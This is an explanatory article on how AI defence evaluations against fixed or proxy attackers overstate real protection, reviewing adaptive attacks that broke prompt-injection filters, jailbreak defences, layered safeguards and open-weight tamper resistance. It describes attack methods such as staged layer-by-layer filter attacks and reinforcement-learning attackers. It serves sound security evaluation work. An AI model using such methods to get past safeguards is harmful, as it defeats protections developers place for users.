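# Proxy-based safety claims for AI defences: why robustness in one test setup can overstate protection in deployment

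## What is a robustness claim that rests on a proxy?

In AI security, a defence is any measure meant to stop a specified misuse of an AI system or a specified attack on it, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering what users type. Developers usually support a new defence with a test in which they attack the defended system and publish how often the attack works. But most readers of that result care about how often attacks will work once the system is in use.

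Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for models that act through tools such as email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated search for attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the same defence in the same setting.

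Both figures are correct. The 2% holds for a fixed list of attacks, and the 96% for an attacker who could try something, look at the result and try again. The 2% becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of protection in use. That reading is a proxy-based safety claim (a plain description, not an established term). Such a claim infers protection in use from results obtained with a proxy, which is a stand-in such as a simulated attacker, a substitute model or a fixed list of attack prompts. Besides Meta SecAlign, Nasr and colleagues broke eleven other defences, fully or in large part, in the same study.

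### What goes into the number

The test pipeline is everything that produces a robustness number: the attacker, the attack budget, the data, the configuration of the system and the scoring method. The attack budget is the limit on the attacker's queries, training steps, data, money or time. The configuration includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of the user's text) and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. A judge, which can be a model or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded.

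A robustness test usually produces an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published jailbreak, an attack in which users try to get a model to do what its designers forbid. The jailbreak's inventors drew 392 responses for each harmful request, picked the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. Suppose each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, or 98% for K = 392. The same system then has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 98% per target, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the testers measured.

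A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence itself, because without one nobody can say what would refute a claim of robustness. If a developer claims only that a filter stops attacks, the claim is false when read literally, because someone who can edit the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can get past the filter. If the developer can answer every successful attack by saying that the claim didn't cover that kind of attacker, nothing can refute it.

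The threat model also limits what critics can claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated limits can be useful research but does not break the defence, since nobody claimed the defence would stop it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is similarly fair when it re-tests several jailbreak defences with a search tailored to each. It describes this as a harder test than the original evaluations set, and its results as "not a correction of the original papers".

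A static attack is one that the attacker fixed before seeing the defence. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence or is produced by optimising against it. Testers often do something in between, running an optimisation algorithm from earlier work unchanged on the new system. The algorithm does search against the defended system, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it may do badly on a new defence simply because its inventors tuned it on older ones. They ask testers to work out why the defence might make existing attacks fail, and then to redesign the attack accordingly.

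### Building with a stand-in and testing with one

Proxies enter at two points, when developers build a defence and when they test it. Meta SecAlign's developers generated example attacks, partly by rule and partly by optimisation, and trained the model to withstand them. Those examples were one proxy, and the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, which they used to test the defence, were the other.

A poor proxy in training weakens the defence itself, because it prepares the model for the wrong thing, and the defence then needs a redesign. If the proxy is poor only in testing, the defence is unaffected but the result is misleading, and another test is needed. Either problem can hide the other. If testers reuse the training attack, the result mostly shows that the defence works on the examples it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues expect such a test to overestimate robustness even if the attack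 was once the strongest available, because the developers have tuned the defence against it.

One defence against distillation illustrates both proxies. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and companies worry that competitors will copy their models this way. Antidistillation sampling is a defence that shifts the teacher's word choices, as it writes, towards words estimated to make a student trained on them perform worse. Computing this estimate requires a student model, and the defender doesn't have the attacker's.

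Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, adopt the original set-up, in which the defence computes its estimates on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the test measures the damage to another, Llama-3.2-3B. Using two models is better practice than using one for both jobs. But the original test also simulated an attacker with fixed behaviour, who sent each of 5,231 mathematics prompts to the teacher once and trained on whatever came back. Judging the building proxy means asking whether the damage carries over from one student to another, while judging the testing proxy means asking whether a real copier would send each prompt only once and clean up nothing before training. Libon and colleagues say that whether such a defence works is undefined until someone specifies the attacker's capabilities.

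### Three gaps between the test and the deployment

To show where a test and a deployment differ, let R(D; a, c, s) be the success rate of attacker a against defence D in configuration c under scoring s, where a includes the attacker's budget and list of goals. A test measures R(D; a₀, c₀, s₀), the success rate for the attacker, configuration and scoring that the testers used. A deployment claim is about R(D; a₁, c₁, s₁), where a₁ covers other attackers, c₁ is the configuration that users actually meet, and s₁ counts true harm instead of the judge's verdict. Choosing which attackers a₁ has to cover is a separate and hard problem.

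Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between a judge's verdict and the true criterion, and they compare interpreting a success rate to interpreting a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years, that figure describes those patients. Concluding that other patients will do as well is an inference that needs its own support.

The difference between the two rates splits into three parts if one changes a single element at a time:

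- Scoring gap = R(D; a₀, c₀, s₁) − R(D; a₀, c₀, s₀)
- Configuration gap = R(D; a₀, c₁, s₁) − R(D; a₀, c₀, s₁)
- Attacker gap = R(D; a₁, c₁, s₁) − R(D; a₀, c₁, s₁)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the three gaps add up to the whole difference.

In an invented example, a developer reports that 2% of attacks succeed. Experts re-read the transcripts and find that the judge missed some harmful answers, so the true rate in the test was 5%. The same attacks succeed 15% of the time on the deployed system, which has a longer system prompt and access to tools. An adaptive attacker succeeds against that deployed system 60% of the time. The gaps of 3, 10 and 45 points add up to the 58-point difference between the reported rate and the adaptive attacker's rate in deployment.

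The share of those points attributed to the attacker, 45 here, depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the judge detects only two in every five real successes and has no false positives, which is why it recorded 2% instead of 5%. If we change the attacker first, and the adaptive attacker truly succeeds 40% of the time in the test configuration, the judge records 16%.

| Order of changes (invented figures) | Success rate at each step | Scoring gap | Configuration gap | Attacker gap |
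|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, configuration, attacker | 2%, 5%, 15%, 60% | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| Attacker, scoring, configuration | 2%, 16%, 40%, 60% | 24 | 20 | 14 |

The judge is equally bad in both rows, but it hides 3 points when few attacks succeed and 24 when many do. No single order is correct, so anyone who quotes a gap should also give the order. Starting with the scoring has a practical advantage, because a faulty judge distorts every later measurement.

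Gaps can also be negative, meaning that the test understates the protection. This can happen when a deployed system has rate limits and account monitoring that the testers left out. It can also happen when a judge counts harmless replies as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges frequently scored safe replies from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as successful attacks.

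Published experiments seldom change only one element at a time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, succeed up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests. One of these is Meta SecAlign, which is meant to stop prompt injections, or attacks through instructions planted in material that the model reads. The static rate covers 420 attacked cases, but the adaptive rate covers only 40, drawn from cases that the paper labels vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. Some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of cases rather than an attacker gap. The jump from 2% to 96% in the AgentDojo case is cleaner evidence of an attacker gap, because Nasr and colleagues kept the same agentic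 setting and checked by hand that their attacks did not exploit weaknesses in the scoring.

A reader also can't correct a static result by adding a standard number of points, because the attacker gap differs from one defence to the next. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares activation consistency training with a rival training method, BCT, on several models. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in the static tests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train an attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against activation consistency training, so anyone choosing by the static results would have picked the weaker defence against adaptive attack. One reversal on one model doesn't show how common reversals are, but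 it is enough to make relying on a static ranking unsafe.

### What a failed attack shows

One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this budget, failed. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry as built into computer security, where no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure.

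A claim that a defence is robust covers every attack the threat model allows, but a test tries only a few of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason. In their example, a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker, however, searches for an input that works instead of picking inputs at random.

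When an attack fails, Carlini and colleagues write, the cause is very often a correctable error in how the testers applied it. Their standard example is gradient masking. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of which small change to the input would push the model furthest towards a mistake. Some defences distort that calculation, so the attack finds nothing and the test result looks the same as if the defence had removed the harmful inputs. Those inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient from queries to the model or by using a different formula.

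Failed attacks are still some evidence of robustness. Months of failure by skilled attackers who know the defence's design are much stronger evidence than success in blocking every prompt on an old list. But the most an empirical test can do, as Nasr and colleagues put it, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Mathematical proofs can partly remove the need to rely on a proxy. For some models, researchers can prove that no change to an input below a given size will alter the output, and this guarantee holds against every attacker who stays within that limit. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but they add that the proofs generally cover a specific set of examples and don't extend to other inputs, which are the ones a deployer cares about.

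Successful attacks are also limited as evidence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, regardless of how hard it was. Their 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign shows that the defence can fail, but it does not predict what share of attacks by ordinary users would succeed. Quoting it as such a prediction would be another proxy-based claim, but a pessimistic one.

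Herley also argues that a successful attack can refute the claim that a set of measures is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, because that would require certifying that a system is secure without it. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a talk on the same argument, he concludes that countermeasures accumulate because there are many ways to argue for adding one and no possible observation that would justify removing one.

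### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

Security practice has long had a settled answer to how much the attacker in a test should know. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and devices, as distinct from the key, which the correspondents could change at will. He argued that an army, unlike a few people sharing a private cipher, has to give its system to many officers, and any engagement in which one of them takes part could compromise it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

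Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, states the modern form of the principle as the requirement that security must lie in the choice of keys alone, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version was "the enemy knows the system".

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and they think it unreasonable to rely on a secret algorithm even when attackers can only send queries. They also argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will withstand an uninformed one with the same goals and capabilities, but that the reverse does not follow. In terms of R, knowledge is part of a, so a test against an uninformed attacker leaves room for an attacker gap that opens when someone describes the design publicly.

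A secret is still acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions. A fixed secret vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the output they received and recover the secret.

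MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden dummy request. It runs the model a second time with this request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model tries to use the same tools again, since the instruction must then have come from the material the model was reading and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a search that used no information about the defence and succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the method and its code, they succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy had lowered the success rate by only 19 points.

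## Why do defences that stop known attacks fail against attackers who adapt?

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone tested defences for chatbots. They work on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. Most early attempts to make classifiers label these images correctly failed, so several groups built detectors to recognise and reject them.

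Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector's parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detection method but not its parameters, so they have to train a substitute detector and hope that an attack on it also works on the original.

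One of the detectors was a classifier retrained with an extra category for altered images. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by the unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained classifier itself, and it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. The classifier had learned to recognise images that fooled its predecessor, but it could still be fooled by other images almost as close to the originals.

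Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. These attacks work by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how far an attempt is from success. The most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so even a tester who knows a defence perfectly can fail to break it by choosing a poor loss function.

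### Breaking the search without removing the weakness

Gradient masking can also make a weak defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design necessarily causes.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change moves the pixel to the next level, and images that fool the classifier still exist.

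The attacker's answer is simple. Let f be the classifier and g the rounding step, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker can run the whole system normally to get its output, but pretend when calculating the gradient that g returns its input unchanged:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is then slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds what it needs.

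Athalye and colleagues found two other ways defences obfuscate gradients. Some defences transform the image at random, which makes the gradient from a single run misleading, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Others repeatedly feed the image through the same computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then restates the problem in different variables to avoid calculating the gradient through the loop.

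"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Almost all of them claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks stayed within the threat model that each defence's own paper had set, so these seven defences did not provide the protection their developers had claimed.

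A defence by Madry and colleagues, which did not obfuscate gradients, kept some of its robustness. It uses adversarial training, in which developers search at every step for the most damaging alteration against the current model, then train the model to label that altered image correctly. Under attack, the model still labelled 47% of the images correctly, compared with between 0% and 9% for the four obfuscating defences tested on the same image collection with the same limit on alterations. However, Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training on one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others.

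After this, more developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each attack must be carefully tuned to its target. When a developer reports that a defence survived adaptive attacks, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how much effort went into the attacks.

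### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues think that language model researchers then forgot these lessons. They believe language model defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier, because developers mostly reuse old lists of attack prompts or run a generic algorithm with little compute.

Part of the reason is that automated attacks work less well on text than on images. An algorithm that needs little compute can break most image defences better than any human could. Text is harder to search because it changes in whole words or word fragments, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. One standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 word fragments, yet people who write attacks by trial and error routinely do better.

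Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can see its internal states and can compute gradients. At the second level, the attacker can only send queries but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text.

All their attacks follow the same loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for proposing more. They ran this loop in four forms:

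- **Gradient:** the algorithm uses gradients to choose which word fragments to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider this form unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per target. Training on the scores improves the attacking model as it goes.
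- **Search:** one language model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the best attempts survive into the next round. The limit was 800 queries per target.
- **Human:** more than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model received the section of each paper that described the defence's method. This automated some of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do, but Nasr and colleagues still wrote a separate scoring function for most of the defences.

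The twelve defences fall into four families, the simplest of which changes only the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text with special symbols so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, but 98% of the reinforcement learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks succeeded against it.

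Defences in the second family train the model on examples of attacks. Besides Meta SecAlign, Nasr and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and reinforcement learning succeeded against both in every case. The third family consists of filters that inspect text separately from the main model. When the main model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got past three of the four filters at least 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

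The last family of defences relies on a secret, like MELON's hidden request. Data Sentinel plants a secret key and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading a suspicious text. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues still got the model to do a different task from the one it had been given, with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect from an undefended model.

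Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure. A jailbreak defence and a prompt injection defence therefore faced different benchmarks, goals and attacks. But the researchers ran the search on AgentDojo for several defences and models, and those results show how much the outcome depends on the underlying model.

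| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
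| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a static test on that model would give even a useless defence a perfect score. The 1% for Spotlighting has a similar explanation. It was measured on Meta SecAlign, where only 5% of static attacks succeeded without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of static attacks only from 30% to 28%.

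Some defences partly succeeded, which the headline figures don't show. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. They ran the search only once per target and say results vary a lot between runs, so the 28-point difference is uncertain. PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

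### What the human attackers added

The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, whereas the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

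A defence can count as broken and still greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON counts as broken because at least one submission succeeded, but an attacker would need many more attempts, and in a deployed system each attempt carries some risk of discovery.

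But these rates are noisy. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

### Does failure under full access matter in practice?

A developer could reply that few real attackers have the access, skill or money of a research team. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, even though they broke almost every deterministic defence they tested, meaning those that treat the same input the same way every time. They gave the attacker full knowledge of several such defences, including a filter for unnatural-looking text and several kinds of protective prompt. In eleven of twelve combinations of defence and model, none of the 50 harmful requests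 was refused, and in the twelfth 2% were.

Chen and colleagues write that these failures don't mean the defences lack practical use, since real attackers usually know less. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. This seems right, but a developer who defends a filter as protection against casual misuse then needs evidence about what casual attackers know and try. A low attack success rate on an old list of prompts is not enough, because casual attackers can copy newer prompts that more skilled people have published.

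The same experiments show how easily a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Against the text filter on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with a limit of 100 search steps. When Chen and colleagues optimised it against the model alone and then tried it on the model with its filter, success fell to 8.0%. In another variant, the text split into word fragments differently during the search and the final test, and success fell to 9.3%. A developer who made either mistake would have reported that the defence stops more than 90% of attacks, although the full attack with 500 steps succeeds 99.3% of the time.

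The same attack was less successful against randomised defences, which change some of the words or characters at random before the model or its safety filter reads them. Between 62% and 88% of responses were still refusals. Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect the true robustness to be quite low, because the attacker could add 20 word fragments to each request, which is enough to change what the request appears to mean. They think randomness disrupts the attack's search, as it did with the image defences of 2018, so the attack misses many inputs that would work.

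The figures for the two kinds of defence therefore can't be compared directly. True robustness can be only slightly lower than a result near 0%, but it can be far lower than a result of 80%. Chen and colleagues say that such defences need a mathematical lower bound alongside the attack results. A randomised defence may still be useful against an attacker whose search the randomness also hinders, but its protection could shrink when someone invents a better search.

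### Training against one family of attacks

The failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign suggest that models trained on examples of attacks learn to resist little beyond those examples. But the comparison is indirect, because the three defences differ in many other ways. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same procedure and settings, and changed only the source of the attacks it learned to refuse.

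One set of attacks came from PAIR, an existing method in which a language model reads the target's refusals and keeps rewriting the request. The other came from an attacker that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for keeping to the original harmful request, so the attacker gained nothing by changing the request into a harmless one that the target would answer.

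They then attacked both defended models with five methods and gave each response a harm score. The score is 0 for a refusal and otherwise rises to 1 with how specific and convincing the answer is. Averaging their results over the two benchmarks gives these figures:

| Attack in the test | Original model | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting after refusals) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
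| TAP (branching search over rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN (mutation and selection) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Across all five attack methods, training on PAIR attacks reduced the mean score by 28.6%, and training on CHASE attacks reduced it by 43.2%. Without the PAIR tests, the first reduction falls to about 9% and the second rises to about 51%. A developer who trained and tested only on PAIR would have reported a reduction of nearly 80% and had no sign that the model was almost as vulnerable as before to three of the other methods.

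Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that their attacker discovered basic strategies that many jailbreaks share. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the model learned more from their attacks than from PAIR's. They did not try a varied collection of attacks from several existing methods, which might have worked as well. They also used only one small model, and language models did all the scoring.

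PAIR remained the hardest attack for the CHASE-trained model. On one benchmark, the model refused only 11% of requests when PAIR could respond to its refusals, the same share as the original model. The same benchmark has a standard test that reuses PAIR prompts not optimised against this model, and there the attack success rate was 0%. The two tests used different judges, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

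In further rounds of training, Markasserithodi and colleagues retrained the attacker against the improved model, then used the new attacks to train the model again. After three rounds, the mean harm score over the five outside methods had fallen from 0.479 at the start to 0.115. The retrained attacker got past the model's refusals in 76% of cases, up from 51% in the first round, but its mean harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the model's answers became vaguer and less convincing. The model therefore improved against an attacker that kept adapting, but that attacker still scored nearly twice as high as the five outside methods did on average.

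The training also made the model less useful. After the first round, it refused none of 100 ordinary requests but complied with only 44.4% of 250 safe requests that look suspicious. It answered 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Its attackers had often used fictional framings, and the model had learned to refuse those framings even when the request was harmless.

### Several safeguards in a row

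Since single safeguards fail, AI companies increasingly combine a filter on the user's request, a model trained to refuse, and a filter on the reply. If each let through 10% of harmful requests and their failures were unrelated, only 0.1% would get past all three. But an attacker who adapts looks for requests that get past all three, so the failures become related.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combined defences in image classification. When an attack was designed for a specific combination, that combination was not much harder to beat than its individual defences. Altered images that fooled one defence also often fooled others.

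McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, built a three-layer defence for a language model and first attacked it with three conventional jailbreak methods, none designed with filters in mind. Against the best version of the defence, the strongest of these methods succeeded on 0% of a set of unambiguously dangerous requests. A staged attack called STACK, which attacks the layers one at a time and combines the results, succeeded on 71%.

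The staged attack did worse than the strongest conventional attack when the model had no filters. Its advantage came entirely from getting past the filters, so the 0% result was evidence only that the conventional attacks were not designed for this kind of system.

The attack's 71% success rate depends on the attacker being able to tell which layer blocked a request, so that they can beat one layer before starting on the next. In a hypothetical system where each of three layers took about 100 attempts to beat, an attacker who could work on them separately would need about 300 attempts, whereas one who had to guess a combination that beat all three at once might need up to a million. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time. They also advise against using publicly available models as filters, because attackers can practise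 on a copy. When they developed the attack on one system and applied it to another without any trial runs on the second, it succeeded on 33% of the requests.

The 71% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for any commercial product. McKenzie and colleagues let their filters reject 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies could accept, which made the attack harder. But companies probably use larger models and train their filters on much more data. The experiment shows that a defence can hold conventional attacks to a 0% success rate and still fail often against an attack aimed at its layers, but it doesn't show how common this is.

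In *STACK*, the technical paper on the same experiments, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) also criticise how developers tested constitutional classifiers, the filters that Anthropic places around some of its models. That evaluation centred on people trying to break the system within a limited time. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this may represent attackers of low to medium sophistication, but argue that it could severely overestimate security against more capable attackers, who can spend longer and build tools for the purpose.

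The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran doesn't conflict with this criticism. A time limit weakens the evidence only when participants fail, and the participants in this contest succeeded.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Nasr and colleagues did not run their search experiments on plan-then-execute defences against prompt injection, such as CaMeL, IPIGuard and Tool Filter, because they expected the attack to fail. These systems decide which tools to use from the user's request alone, before they read any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in an email arrives too late to add a new action to the plan. In most of the tasks they had selected, this guaranteed that the attack would fail.

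This kind of protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so new wording should not weaken it. But the evidence for it is an argument about the design rather than a record of failed attacks, and that argument holds only if developers build the system so that untrusted material cannot alter the plan. Even then, false information in an email can end up in a summary that the user asked for.

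The main drawback of these designs is that they make the assistant less useful. If a user asks an assistant to read a message and do what it requests, the assistant can't settle on its actions before reading the message. Nasr and colleagues say that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what the system can do. A fair test would therefore need to include tasks in which what the assistant reads has to influence its plan, but most of the tasks in their experiments did not require this.

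## Do safeguards in released models survive further training?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond to an attack by adding a filter, closing an account or retraining the model, and the attacker then has to start again. The company loses these options when it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that developers can't restrict access to weights that are already public or control the inputs and outputs of a copy on someone else's machine.

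Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and attackers can change those too, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small amount of new data. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning undid a model's training to refuse harmful requests after only a few weight updates. Researchers have therefore tried to improve tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal representations.

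Publishing a model's weights also gives the attacker the last move. The operator of a hosted model can keep changing its defences after an attack, but a developer who publishes the weights has to settle on a defence before release. The attacker can then study the model and choose the training data, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into updates), the learning rate (the size of each update) and the duration. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that developers can't solve this by training their defence for longer, because the attacker sets a training budget afterwards. A durable defence has to hold at larger budgets than its developers tried.

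### How developers build a future attacker into training

A useful attack has to make the model harmful and keep it capable. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that developers try to prevent one or the other. Anchoring is meant to stop harmful training from working, while self-destruction lets it work but is meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process.

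Either way, developers train the model by minimising a loss function. All fifteen defences start from the same basic loss:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's weights. L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it handles ordinary requests well. Zloczower and colleagues sort the defences into four templates by how developers modify this loss.

| Template | Training loss | What developers assume about the attack | Examples |
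|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | max L_align(θ + δ) over δ in Δ, plus λL_c(θ) | It shifts the weights or internal activations by a limited amount δ | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h) | It needs internal representations that the developers have scrambled | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | It resembles a short training run | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
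| Coupling of harm to loss of capability | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c) | It can't make the model harmful without also damaging it | SDD, SEAM |

Δ is the set of shifts the developers prepare for. L_h is the model's error when predicting harmful answers, so subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. D_h is a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, and D_c is a set of ordinary tasks. R_purge rewards removing useful structure from the model's activations on D_h, and L_couple ties progress on D_h to worse performance on D_c. α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

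The simulated-attack template states its assumption about the attacker most openly:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack copies the model, with its current weights θ, and trains the copy on D_h for one or more steps, which gives new weights θ′. R is a penalty that the developers compute on this attacked copy (not the success rate R used earlier), and λ sets how much it counts relative to normal good behaviour. The developers adjust θ, not θ′, so they are looking for starting weights from which the attack works poorly.

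The choice of R determines how the attack fails. Booster uses anchoring, with a penalty that grows with the progress made in one simulated step of harmful training. CTRAP uses self-destruction, training the attacked copy to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error word.

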